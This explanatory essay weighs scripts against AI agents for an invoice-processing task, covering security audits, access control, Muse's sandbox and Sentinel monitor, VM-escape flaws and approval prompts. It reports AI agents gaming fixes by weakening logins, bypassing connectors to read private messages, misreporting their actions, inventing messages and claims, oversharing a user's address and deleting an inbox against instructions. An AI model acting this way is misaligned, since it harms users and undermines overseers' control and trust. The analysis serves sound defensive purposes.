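Beginners can notice a wrong total, but they may not notice insecure code, because it usually works. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 web applications that people had put online after building them almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions. They found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the applications, or 91%. They rated about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they found critical or high in severity. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites an early study of GitHub Copilot that found vulnerable code in about 40% of security-sensitive cases. The two rates aren't comparable, because an AI has many more chances to make a mistake in a whole application than in one piece of code.

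The 91% figure doesn't apply to Ana's script either. The flaws that made up 60% of the total were missing limits on who can see or change what, faulty logins, and input that the application runs as code or commands. The first two matter mainly when strangers can reach an application over the internet, and her script doesn't accept connections. Being short doesn't make it safe, though. Applications with up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.22 in those with more than 20,000, although only 15 of the audited applications were in the smallest group.

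In more than half of the vulnerabilities, the agent's code broke a rule that the user hadn't stated. Ana's script could do the same. Anyone can email her an attachment, and if the script saves it under the sender's filename, a malicious name could make it overwrite a file outside the invoice folder. She is unlikely to think of that when she describes the task, and testing the script on last month's invoices won't reveal it.

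Repairs can also introduce flaws. In 100 cases, the agent got rid of an error by weakening a protection, for example by adding a way to log in with a fixed password when the normal login failed. If Ana asks her agent to "make the error go away", the agent might change the script to skip any invoice the script can't read.

Deng and colleagues then tested what helps. For each of 70 vulnerabilities, they restored the project to its state before the flaw and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times under each of eight conditions.

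| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| Same, plus a request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same, plus a skill with security advice | 11.9% |
| Same, plus a request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Same, plus a request that the agent review its changes | 23.8% |
| Same request, stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
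| Same request, weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Ana can make the most effective change without any technical knowledge, since it only adds a phrase to her request. Adding technical detail made the results worse, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less judgment. These percentages come from tasks that had already gone wrong once, so they don't measure how often new code is insecure. In about a fifth of the runs in which the flaw came back, the agent had recognized the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning. Ana should read the warnings in her agent's reply and ask it to fix whatever they describe.

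### A script that its owner can't read

People who prefer scripts to agents argue that a script is safer because it is fixed and anyone can read what it will do. Malik similarly argues that people can check fixed code before it runs, whereas they have to catch an agent's mistakes during the run. One objection is that Ana can't read code, so a script is no more transparent to her than an agent.

Fixed code still has its benefits despite that objection. If the script read the electricity company's layout correctly last month, it will read the same layout correctly tomorrow, so her test remains reliable in a way that an agent's good trial run doesn't. The script also repeats its mistakes, which makes them easier to find, because checking one invoice from each supplier catches any error that affects all of that supplier's bills. Until she checks, however, she underpays the print shop every time.

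The objection is stronger for flaws that don't show up in the spreadsheet, such as a mailbox password stored where others can find it. Even for visible faults, reading the code can save a lot of time. When the mail sorter in Seehorn and colleagues' study didn't work as intended, the software engineer read the code and found that her criteria for which mail was worth opening never reached the model. Ana would have seen only bad sorting, and might have spent an evening rewording her request.

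She can get help, though. A programmer could read 200 lines in an hour, and another AI could read them in a minute and list everything the script can send, delete or overwrite. Deng and colleagues' audit gives some idea of how reliable AI reviewers are. Their system of AI auditors found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application. On the 200 real applications, it reported 2,125 distinct possible flaws, of which 1,186 proved genuine, so Ana should expect false alarms. Neither a programmer nor another AI can review an agent's decisions in advance like this.

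For decades, people have also run programs they didn't understand. An office worker inherits a spreadsheet macro from a colleague who has left, or someone copies a script from a forum because commenters say it works. Such programs often do their job for years, though they may contain errors that nobody has noticed, as many spreadsheets do. Ana's script is new and she is its only user, whereas a popular forum script has had many users to find its faults, and an old macro has at least processed years of real invoices.

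On the other hand, Ana's script fits her own suppliers, while she would have to adapt a copied one without understanding it. She can also ask an agent to explain or repair her script, whereas the author of an inherited macro may be impossible to reach. But office workers tend to leave such a macro alone for fear of breaking it, so its past use is still evidence that it works. An agent can rewrite Ana's script in a minute, and each new version is untested until she reruns last month's invoices.

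## Access to accounts, passwords and private data

The risk of an automation depends on both how much it can access and how freely it can act there. Cron runs Ana's invoice script with her own permissions, so one bad line could delete her photos or copy her tax returns. In practice, the script touches only the mailbox, folder and spreadsheet named in its code. An agent may have access to less, but it decides during each run how to use that access.

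### What each kind of automation can reach

Ana could limit what a cron job can access on her computer by creating a second user account that can open only the invoice folder and the spreadsheet, and running the job from that account's crontab. This would not limit what the script can do in her online accounts. It can reach her mailbox only because she gave it a password or an access token, and an ordinary mailbox password allows reading, sending and deleting.

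A rule-based service such as IFTTT doesn't run on Ana's computer, so it can't open her files there, but it holds an access token for each online service she connects. The token often allows more than her rule needs. For example, a rule that only saves attachments to an online folder might rely on a token that can also delete files. The computer scientist Earlence Fernandes and colleagues examined IFTTT's tokens and found that most of the services they studied gave IFTTT more access than its triggers and actions could use. IFTTT's menus don't offer this extra access, but someone who broke into IFTTT could use it on many people's accounts at once. Fernandes and colleagues proposed tokens that each work for only one rule.

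A single agent may hold tokens for email and a calendar, use a browser that is already logged in to shops, and pay by card. The logged-in browser gives the broadest access, because a website can't easily distinguish the agent from its user and usually lets it do everything the user can.

Some companies therefore try to keep agents out. JPMorgan Chase won't let agents into customers' accounts, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site, according to *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026). The restaurant booking service Resy deletes the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reports. If Ana banks with Chase, her agent can't check her account to see whether she has paid a bill, so she still needs the "Paid" column in her spreadsheet.

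### The least access that the invoice task needs

Security specialists recommend giving software only the access its task requires (the principle of least privilege), and Ana's task requires very little.

| Step | Least access needed | What a connector often allows |
|---|---|---|
| Find new invoices | read messages from suppliers | read the whole mailbox, and sometimes send or delete mail |
| Save the attachments | add files to one folder | read and change files in all folders |
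| Enter the details | read and edit one spreadsheet | read and edit every spreadsheet |
| Warn Ana | send a message to Ana | send a message to anyone |

The task doesn't require a payment card, a logged-in browser or permission to write to suppliers, so Ana can refuse any request for them when she sets up the agent.

The first row is the hardest to fix. Email services commonly offer a read-only permission, but it tends to cover the entire mailbox, including old contracts, letters from a doctor and password-reset emails. Many websites let people who have forgotten a password choose a new one through an emailed link, so anyone who can read Ana's inbox may be able to take over her other accounts. This makes read-only access to email much riskier than read-only access to a spreadsheet.

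Ana can get around this without programming by opening a second mailbox for invoices and connecting the agent only to that one. She can ask her suppliers to write to it, or set a filter in her main mailbox to forward their messages. She should filter by sender, because a filter that looks for the word "invoice" has the same weakness as the script's keyword test. A new supplier's first bill would still go to her main inbox, and she would have to forward it herself.

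### How Muse separates the agent from the accounts

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes manipulate it through the material it reads. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, describes the design, which puts several barriers between the agent and the user's accounts. If Ana gave Muse her invoice task, a run would involve these parts:

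1. Muse works on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in Meta's cloud. Each user has a separate one, with its own browser and storage, so Ana's agent doesn't share a machine with anyone else's.
2. The agent and its tools run in a closed-off part of that machine, the runtime cell, which has its own file system. Even if the agent gained full control of the cell, it would not control the rest of the machine, where the security software and more sensitive data are.
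3. The language model runs outside the virtual machine, so Muse sends it the text it needs to choose the next step. Separate models and classifiers check what goes to the main model and what comes back, partly for signs of prompt injection.
4. To fetch the invoices, Muse has to use Ana's email credentials, but it never sees them. A service outside the cell holds the real ones, and the agent works with stand-ins that Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, calls surrogate tokens. Passwords that Ana types into Muse's browser get the same protection.
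5. Every request to the outside world has to go through Sentinel, a separate process that the agent can't override. Sentinel compares the request with the permissions already in force, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to Ana. Her permission to read email would cover fetching the invoices. If the agent tried to write to a supplier, she would normally get an approval request.

Sentinel sends approval requests to the user without passing them through the model, so a manipulated agent can't reword them. Muse can pay with a single-use card number, which hides the real number from both the agent and the shop.

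Users can also narrow the permissions that Sentinel enforces. According to Axios, they can allow reading but not writing, and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Ana could let Muse read her mail and edit her spreadsheet but not send anything. This access is closer to least privilege than that of a typical IFTTT token. She can set it up in plain language, whereas creating a separate user account for a cron job takes some knowledge of Linux.

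Hiding a password prevents the agent from revealing it, but the agent can still use whatever the password opens. If a fraudulent invoice tricked Muse into searching Ana's mailbox for contracts, Sentinel might detect only that an agent was reading mail, which Ana has allowed. Protection is stronger at the next step, when Muse tries to send the contracts somewhere, but it weakens if Sentinel refers the request to Ana and she approves it without reading it. This is a realistic worry, because Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests.

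### What Meta itself can see

The barriers around Muse protect Ana from her agent and from other users, but they don't prevent Meta from accessing her data. At launch, Meta's policies forbade the company from looking inside a user's virtual machine, but David Singleton, a Meta vice president of engineering, acknowledged in an interview that it was technically possible, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Many cloud services have similar access, and an ordinary email provider can usually read its customers' mail. But Muse can bring mail, calendar, health and financial data together in one place.

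Meta also trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. It promises not to share conversations or data from the virtual machine with its advertising systems. Ana should opt out of training before connecting her mailbox, because the invoices in it contain her suppliers' prices and bank details, and the suppliers can't opt out themselves.

To address the first problem, Meta promised in September to release Muse Confidential VM "later this year". It would encrypt the whole machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. The machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator should not be able to read. As of early December 2026, Meta did not appear to have released it, so people who set up Muse now still have to trust the company's policy.

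When Confidential VM arrives, its security will depend on details that users can't check for themselves. Meta already uses similar technology in WhatsApp to let AI features summarize messages without exposing them to the company. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems in that system, eight of them severe. Meta has since patched the severe ones. The audit is a reason to expect flaws in a first version of Confidential VM, but also evidence that outside experts can find them. Muse's model runs outside the virtual machine, so the text sent to the model would need equally strong protection.

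### Flaws in the walls between users

Millions of virtual machines run on Meta's computers, so a flaw in the software that separates them could affect many people. Such a flaw could allow an escape, in which a program breaks out of its virtual machine and reaches the computer that runs it or other people's virtual machines.

*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta found several such flaws shortly before launch. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases. The problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends on it. According to an internal post, this work began on August 27, less than two weeks before the release, and lasted a "handful of weeks", which suggests that some of it continued after people had begun connecting their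 accounts.

An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not unusual, and there is no sign that anyone used these flaws to steal data. The claim about a breach is one person's account of colleagues' opinions, but the internal post independently confirms that the work was rushed.

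Outside researchers found more after the launch. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. A researcher reported it through Meta's bug bounty program, which pays people for finding security problems. Reuters says Meta first rated the flaw third-highest on its severity scale. The program pays up to $300,000 for an escape that reaches Meta's own systems and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Payments that large give researchers a good reason to report a flaw instead of selling it.

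### Messages and photos that users had not connected

Several people have found Muse using private data they thought it could not access. These reports come mainly from Meta employees, who test products and post complaints in an internal feedback group.

In the first incident, which an employee described in September, an agent got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos, Paul reported for Reuters. The user had asked it to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. Meta did not respond to questions about this incident.

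In November, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by the AI agent Muse (Paul, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*). Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, a messaging app known for its privacy. She wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

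Signal encrypts messages end to end, so nobody, including Signal, can read them on the way from one phone to the other. But the phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and any program with permission to read notifications or the screen can then read the message.

Reuters worked with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organization, to try to reproduce the problem. When testers asked Muse for Signal messages on an Android phone, it took them from notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility settings, which let disabled people operate a computer with other software. In both cases Muse bypassed its own connectors and used permissions granted during setup. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same requests failed on an iPhone. The tests confirmed that Muse could read the messages when asked, which is less alarming than a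 reminder nobody asked for.

Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. It told Ma that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm again in the settings. It also pointed out that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain why one employee found the Android permission already on but doesn't explain the results of the outside tests.

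Meta's defense is probably right about the permissions, but it doesn't address the main problem. Someone who allows "screen recording" so that an agent can click buttons may not realize that this also covers every private message that appears on the screen. Muse can read more than its list of connectors shows, even though the list looks complete.

Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, seems to have run into the same difference on a Mac. Aten was exchanging messages with a podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse suggested turning the conversation into a column. It also mentioned a message from Aten's editor. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Aten remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to messages, and that Muse gave a false account of what it had done when asked. Aten probably refused the connection to the Messages app but had allowed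 another route to the messages during setup. In November, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over the data agents use, which suggests that it also saw a problem in how the permissions worked.

Ana can avoid this problem because Muse doesn't need access to her screen or notifications to handle her invoices. If she uses Muse on the web and connects only a mailbox and a spreadsheet, it can't see her Signal messages. If she also wants it on her phone, she can refuse it notification access or set Signal to hide message text in its notifications.

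### Bank balances that may have been invented

Another Meta employee regularly chatted with Muse about weather and tides for fishing. In one message in November, Muse also told him that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. He had never told Muse about a bank account and feared that it was sending him someone else's information. Other employees got messages about a childcare request and product orders that weren't theirs.

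Muse may have mixed up accounts, which would mean the isolation between virtual machines had failed, a far more serious problem than reading a notification. Or the model may have made up the balances, in which case no data leaked. The exact amounts don't show which happened, because a language model can invent a plausible balance to the cent as easily as a round number.

Meta said that many of the messages were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that it had already addressed them. Ma reports that a member of Meta's AI team told employees that built-in prompts encourage Muse to contact users between conversations, and that the model sometimes invented something to say. The inventions tended toward "the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security, and some people got updates on Bitcoin they may never have owned.

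That explanation is plausible because it accounts for why the messages arrived unprompted and were so varied. But Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real or invented, and Meta has an interest in the less damaging answer. Checking whether any customer had those two balances that day would be a convincing test, but only the banks could do it, or Meta if the data had passed through its systems.

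Even if the agent only made up the bank balance, that is a nuisance for Ana, because it could also make up an overdue invoice. A script can misread an invoice, but it doesn't send her messages about a bank she has never mentioned.

### Shared chats that strangers could open

Muse users could also share a conversation by creating a link that worked for anyone who had it. Many services offer such links and put a long random code in the address so that nobody can guess it. Muse's codes were long enough, but Meta put them in the wrong part of the address.

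Before a browser can open a page, it has to look up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. The lookup includes the site's name, such as "example.com", but not the rest of the page's address. Some companies record these lookups and sell searchable collections of them. Muse put a shared chat's title and secret code in the site name, so whenever someone opened the chat, both could end up in those collections.

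TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) reports that the security firm Claroc searched one such collection and found more than 6,800 Muse links. Claroc opened a few hundred. Most were unremarkable, but some contained private documents, including a small-business owner's loan application, a list of a real estate investor's mortgages and income, and a company's revenue review meant for its chief executive. They opened in an ordinary browser without a login.

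The 6,800 figure is a count of links, not leaked secrets. Claroc didn't ask the people involved whether they had meant the chats to be public. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the chats, but it couldn't tell whether others had found them first. After Claroc reported the problem on October 8, Meta paused the sharing feature while it considered changes to how people could discover the links.

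None of Muse's main barriers would have prevented this, because the users chose to share the pages, the agent did nothing wrong, and the virtual machines stayed separate. People had relied on a link being private, as they might with a shared document. If Ana wants her accountant to see the week's invoices, she should invite the accountant's own account to the spreadsheet, so that a leaked link won't work for anyone else.

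### Dots, Cue and OpenClaw

Much more is known publicly about Muse's failures than about its competitors' failures, partly because Muse has so many users and because reporters have seen posts in which Meta's employees discuss its problems. The public record is therefore not enough to conclude that the competitors are safer.

OpenAI's Dots, like Muse, can access a person's emails, logins and calendar events (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). For both, the most useful precaution is to connect only the apps a task requires.

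A Cue agent has its own email address, so Ana could forward her suppliers' invoices to it and share one spreadsheet with it, much as she would with a new bookkeeper. The agent would never have to log in as her. If something went wrong, she could stop forwarding the mail and remove the agent from the spreadsheet without changing any passwords. An attacker who took over the agent would get the invoices and any money in its wallet, but not her inbox or bank account. This works less well for tasks that need the user's own accounts, such as finding an old message or changing a flight booked under the user's name. If Ana connects her main mailbox to the agent for such a task, she loses most of the advantage of keeping its accounts separate from hers.

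OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and keeps its files there, so no agent company stores them all. However, the text the agent reads still goes to the language model's provider unless the owner also runs the model at home. Meta modeled Muse on OpenClaw, but OpenClaw has no company-run virtual machine around each agent. By default, it can therefore have the broad rights of a cron job while also deciding what to do.

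The owner also becomes responsible for security, which the company handles in a cloud product. OpenClaw has a control panel that opens in a web browser, and anyone who gets into it can give the agent orders. In early 2026, security researchers scanning the internet found thousands of installations that strangers could reach. Many of these still required a password or key, but some did not. An intruder could read the owner's conversations with the agent, copy the keys to connected services, or have the agent run commands on the computer.

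An owner can expose the agent's control panel to the internet without realizing it, for instance by changing a network setting to reach the panel from a phone while away from home. The agent keeps working normally, so nothing prompts the owner to check. An ordinary cron job carries no comparable risk, because cron has no web page and doesn't accept instructions over the internet.

Someone who wants OpenClaw anyway can run it on a spare computer that has no personal files, give it a separate mailbox, and make its control panel unreachable from the internet. These steps recreate much of the protection that Muse's virtual machine and Cue's separate identities provide, but they take about as much skill as setting up a cron job. Ana has neither that skill nor a spare computer, so a cloud agent connected only to an invoice mailbox and one spreadsheet is safer for her, even though she has to trust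 the company that runs it.

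## When the agent must ask first

Connecting an agent to one mailbox and one spreadsheet limits where it can do damage, but Ana still has to decide what it may do there without asking her. Someone who writes a script makes all of these decisions before it first runs, while an agent's user makes some in advance and others when the agent asks.

Lecture slides from UT Austin point out that unattended systems such as cron jobs have no one to ask, so approval exists only where somebody builds it. A programmer could build it into Ana's script, for example by having the script put reminders to suppliers in a "drafts" folder and send only the ones she moves to an "approved" folder. IFTTT rules are normally similar to cron jobs, since switching on a rule approves all its future runs. Agents come with approval requests built in, which saves Ana the programming, but she has to answer them.

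### How Muse, Dots and ChatGPT decide when to ask

Cloudscape, Amazon's guidelines for designing software, describes three options for approving an agent's action: this time, for the rest of the conversation, or always. The last option, a standing permission, is tempting for a daily task because with the other two the user may have to answer the same question every morning.

Muse asks the user when an action needs a permission Muse doesn't have, and Sentinel enforces the answer from outside the model. Meta says the user must also approve each purchase separately, even if they have connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). So if Ana tells Muse to buy printer paper every month, she will have to approve each order.

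Dots may do background research on their own initiative, but only with tools that can't change anything. Users can also write Custom Rules that block an action or require approval for it, Keverenge reports, and Dots always leave password changes to the user. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a Dot suggested two dinner deliveries to someone working late. After the user picked one, the Dot prepared the order and waited for approval before placing it.

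ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, relied more on the model's judgment. OpenAI trained it to ask before consequential actions such as purchases, to require the user's supervision for some tasks such as sending email, and to refuse bank transfers. This training does not guarantee that the model will ask every time. In OpenAI's tests of risky actions, the earlier agent Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

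OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the permission settings that ChatGPT now also has for connected apps. The last column of the table shows what each setting would probably mean for Ana's task.

| Setting | What ChatGPT may do without asking | Ana's run at 07:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | nothing | waits before reading her mail |
| Allow read actions | read | finds the invoices, then waits before saving them |
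| Allow low-risk actions (the default) | read and make low-risk changes | may stop before saving files or adding rows |
| Allow all actions | anything the app supports | finishes without her |

It's unclear whether ChatGPT would ask by default before adding a row to a spreadsheet. OpenAI doesn't list every low-risk action, but its examples of actions that may need more review include creating or editing a file, sending an email, and sharing sensitive information. Adding a row could count as a low-risk action or as editing a file. ChatGPT may also refuse a risky action instead of asking, in which case Ana would find the spreadsheet incomplete without having been asked anything.

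Mistral, a French AI company, uses a different rule for its agent, Work. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says Work will ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. That rule is easier to understand than "low-risk", but it would interrupt Ana every morning.

ChatGPT users can choose a different setting for each connected account, which suits Ana better than one setting for everything. She could let the agent only read in her mailbox without asking and, if the option is available, take any action in an account that holds only her invoice folder and spreadsheet. Then the run can finish without her, but the agent still has to ask before it sends any email. Tightening a setting later doesn't disconnect the account.

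### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for one day, as TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reported. Chatbots Behaving Badly, a blog by the commentator Markus Brinsa, gives the most detailed account. One listing was for a used Logitech keyboard at 15 Canadian dollars. Robb gave Muse pickup times, payment options and his address as the pickup location, and told it to keep conversations "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, the choices were "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and he chose the second.

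A buyer named Usman offered $10. Muse accepted and sent him the street address. Usman drove half an hour with his wife and daughter, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*. They arrived at about 9:15 p.m., and Usman sent a photo of the door. At 9:27 he got a reply from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming. Usman left at 9:38, and Robb got a negative rating.

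Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Robb found out only afterward, when Muse told him. Usman, whatever his legal position, had no reason to suspect he was dealing with software, because the messages came from Robb's account and were written as if by Robb.

Robb asked Muse why it had given out his address. Muse answered that it had taken the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to include the address in those replies, and added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." This explanation fits the facts, but a language model writes such explanations after the event, and they can be wrong. By Robb's account, he then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but when he tested it with friends, it shared the address again.

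### Meta's reply and the outcome

David Singleton, the Meta vice president, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He said Meta had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Sood noted at the time that this didn't explain what had happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots didn't prove Muse had exceeded its permissions.

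By October 19, Robb had offered an explanation. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Meta talked with him about what went wrong. He learned that Muse had shared the address under the "always allow" permission he gave when he first let it into his Marketplace profile. He said he had expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, regardless of that setting. Meta does not appear to have published any findings.

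Meta did admit a separate mistake, in which Muse suggested to a buyer for another item that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Robb and Usman have since made amends. Robb has disconnected Muse from most of his apps but would consider using it again.

### What Robb permitted, meant and could have foreseen

Singleton's general statement seems to hold for the address, since Muse had asked for permission and Robb had given it. But a permission can cover an action the person never meant to allow, and the case looks different for each of Muse's actions.

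| What Muse did | Did Robb permit it? | Did he mean to? | Could he have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered buyers without asking | yes | yes | yes |
| Gave a buyer his address | apparently, through "Allow Always" | not without a check | partly, since a buyer has to know where to go |
| Accepted $10 instead of $15 | apparently, through the same choice | not without a check | partly, since Marketplace buyers often haggle |
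| Said he was at home | only in the sense that it was a reply | no | hardly |
| Offered another item for $100 under his minimum | no | no | no, because he had set a limit |

Robb took "Allow Always" to mean that Muse could answer messages. But accepting an offer or giving out an address also means sending a message. A permission system that checks only whether the agent may send messages treats "Yes, it's still available" and "Come to my building at nine" the same way. The UT Austin slides give a similar example of a program that enters students' grades, where the computer's access controls can't check whether a grade is correct.

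Meta's rule for purchases doesn't cover this gap. It requires an agent to ask before buying a $10 keyboard, but Robb was selling one. No money left his account, and the most valuable thing he gave away was his address.

Robb bears some responsibility because he typed in the address and chose the broader permission. He has said that his settings were partly to blame, though he also found the request easy to overlook. Meta was better placed to prevent the problem because it could foresee that selling on Marketplace involves haggling and home addresses, whereas Robb was trying the product for the first time. Two more setup questions, asking for the lowest acceptable price and when to reveal the address, would have addressed most of what went wrong, but they would not have stopped Muse from making up that he was at home.

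### An instruction that disappeared

Robb never explicitly told Muse to check with him before the sale, but Summer Yue did give her agent such an instruction. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. She called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

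Yue had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was much larger, and by her account its size triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary to save space. The summary left out her instruction.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the limit is 200,000 tokens and an average email takes 500, the model runs out of room after 400 emails. The software then asks it to summarize what has happened so far and continues from the summary, which might read: "The user wants to clean up the inbox. 400 emails reviewed, 260 suggested for deletion." This summary is accurate, but it gives the model no reason to wait, so deleting the emails looks like the obvious next step.

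This also explains why the trial went well. A test inbox of 50 emails would take 25,000 tokens, far below the limit, so the software would never need to summarize them. Ana's daily run is short too. But if an agent kept one long conversation going for months, its summaries could leave out a rule she gave it in the first week.

An instruction won't be lost this way if it is saved in a file that the software shows the model at the start of every run, or again after each summary. The model can still misread it or give it too little weight. Robb's second instruction, to stop sharing his address, was apparently recent when Muse broke it, so forgetting was probably not the cause.

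A limit outside the model works differently. When the model requests a deletion, an ordinary program looks up the user's settings before it passes the request on:

```
if the action deletes email and the user has not approved it:
    stop and ask the user
```

These lines are never part of the conversation, so no summary can remove them. They still apply if the model forgets the rule or decides that it no longer applies. Sentinel works on this principle, and so does an access token that can read email but not delete it. Such a token would have kept the agent from deleting anything in Yue's inbox while still letting it give her a list of suggestions.

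These limits can still have gaps. If the program blocks deletion through the email connector but the agent also has a browser logged in to the same mailbox, the agent could delete messages there. A limit also can cover only what somebody can define in advance. A program can easily enforce "never delete", but "don't say anything I would find embarrassing" requires judgment, which means relying on a model again.

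### How people answer approval requests

An approval request protects people only if they read it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests. This could reflect carelessness, but most of what a good coding agent proposes is reasonable, so a user who checked every request carefully might approve just as many. Telling the two apart would require a study that planted harmful requests among the normal ones and measured how many people noticed them.

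Anthropic reported in February 2026 that people let Claude Code act without asking more often as they gain experience. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

These people seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which may well be a better use of their attention. But most of them are programmers who can recognize a bad command and are at the computer to stop it. Ana is probably making coffee at 07:00, so if she switches to automatic approval, nobody is watching until she opens the spreadsheet.

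Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied a similar problem in web browsers for their 2013 paper *Alice in Warningland*, which covered more than 25 million security warnings shown to users of Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which is supposed to prove that the site is genuine. Firefox users clicked through 33%. For warnings about malicious software and fake login pages, the rates were between 7% and 23%, depending on the browser.

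The low rates show that people do not ignore every warning. Chrome users had some reason to ignore certificate warnings, which often appear on harmless sites whose owners have made a technical mistake. The gap between the browsers suggests that design also matters, though the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

People quickly pay less attention to a warning when it is repeated. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time someone saw the same warning, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. An agent's approval requests usually have the same layout and buttons, and only the description of the action changes.

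Another weakness of standing permissions is that people give them before they know what will happen. Felt and other researchers found in 2012 that only 17% of Android users in their study looked at the permissions an app requested when they installed it. In a related survey, only 3% of respondents could correctly answer three questions about what such permissions allowed. Robb's "Allow Always" prompt was much like those permission requests. It appeared at the start, when he wanted to get going, and described a general power instead of a particular message to a particular buyer.

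### Too many requests or too few

Suppose Ana's agent asks before every change, and two invoices arrive each morning. It asks before saving each of the two files, before adding each of the two rows and before sending her the warning. That makes five requests a day, or 1,250 over 250 weekdays. Answering them at ten seconds each takes about three and a half hours a year, which is tolerable. But the work she wanted done by the time she sat down can't be finished until she approves it, and if five of the 1,250 proposals are wrong, she has to spot them among 1,245 correct ones.

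A rough calculation shows which requests are worth making. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the user would catch the error when asked, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose each request takes ten seconds of Ana's time, worth 10 cents, 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, and she would catch half of the errors. A wrong row in the spreadsheet might cost her $10 to sort out, so asking about a row saves 5 cents on average, less than the 10 cents it costs. Asking before a $240 payment that could go to the wrong account saves $1.20 on average. These figures are invented, but they show why one rule for all actions works badly. The share of errors she catches, d, isn't fixed, because each unnecessary request makes Ana a little less likely to read the next one. Asking about rows therefore also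 weakens her check on payments.

Agent companies and users have several ways to ask less often while keeping the risk low:

- A spending limit allows small purchases and stops large ones. If Ana's agent could spend up to $50 a month on office supplies, the most she could lose in a month is $50. Muse's rule of one approval per purchase is safer but makes repeat orders less convenient. A spending limit would have done nothing for Robb.
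- Delayed sending gives the user time to step in. The agent could hold every message to an outsider for an hour and show it to the user in the meantime. This suits a reminder to a supplier, but a Marketplace buyer may go elsewhere, and the delay is useless if the user doesn't look.
- Grouping requests means one interruption instead of five. The agent finishes everything that needs no approval and then shows a single list. Long lists bring back the old problem, because people may approve the whole list after reading the first line.
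- An agent can ask only before actions that are hard to undo. It may add a row freely, because Ana can delete the row, but it has to ask before emailing a supplier.

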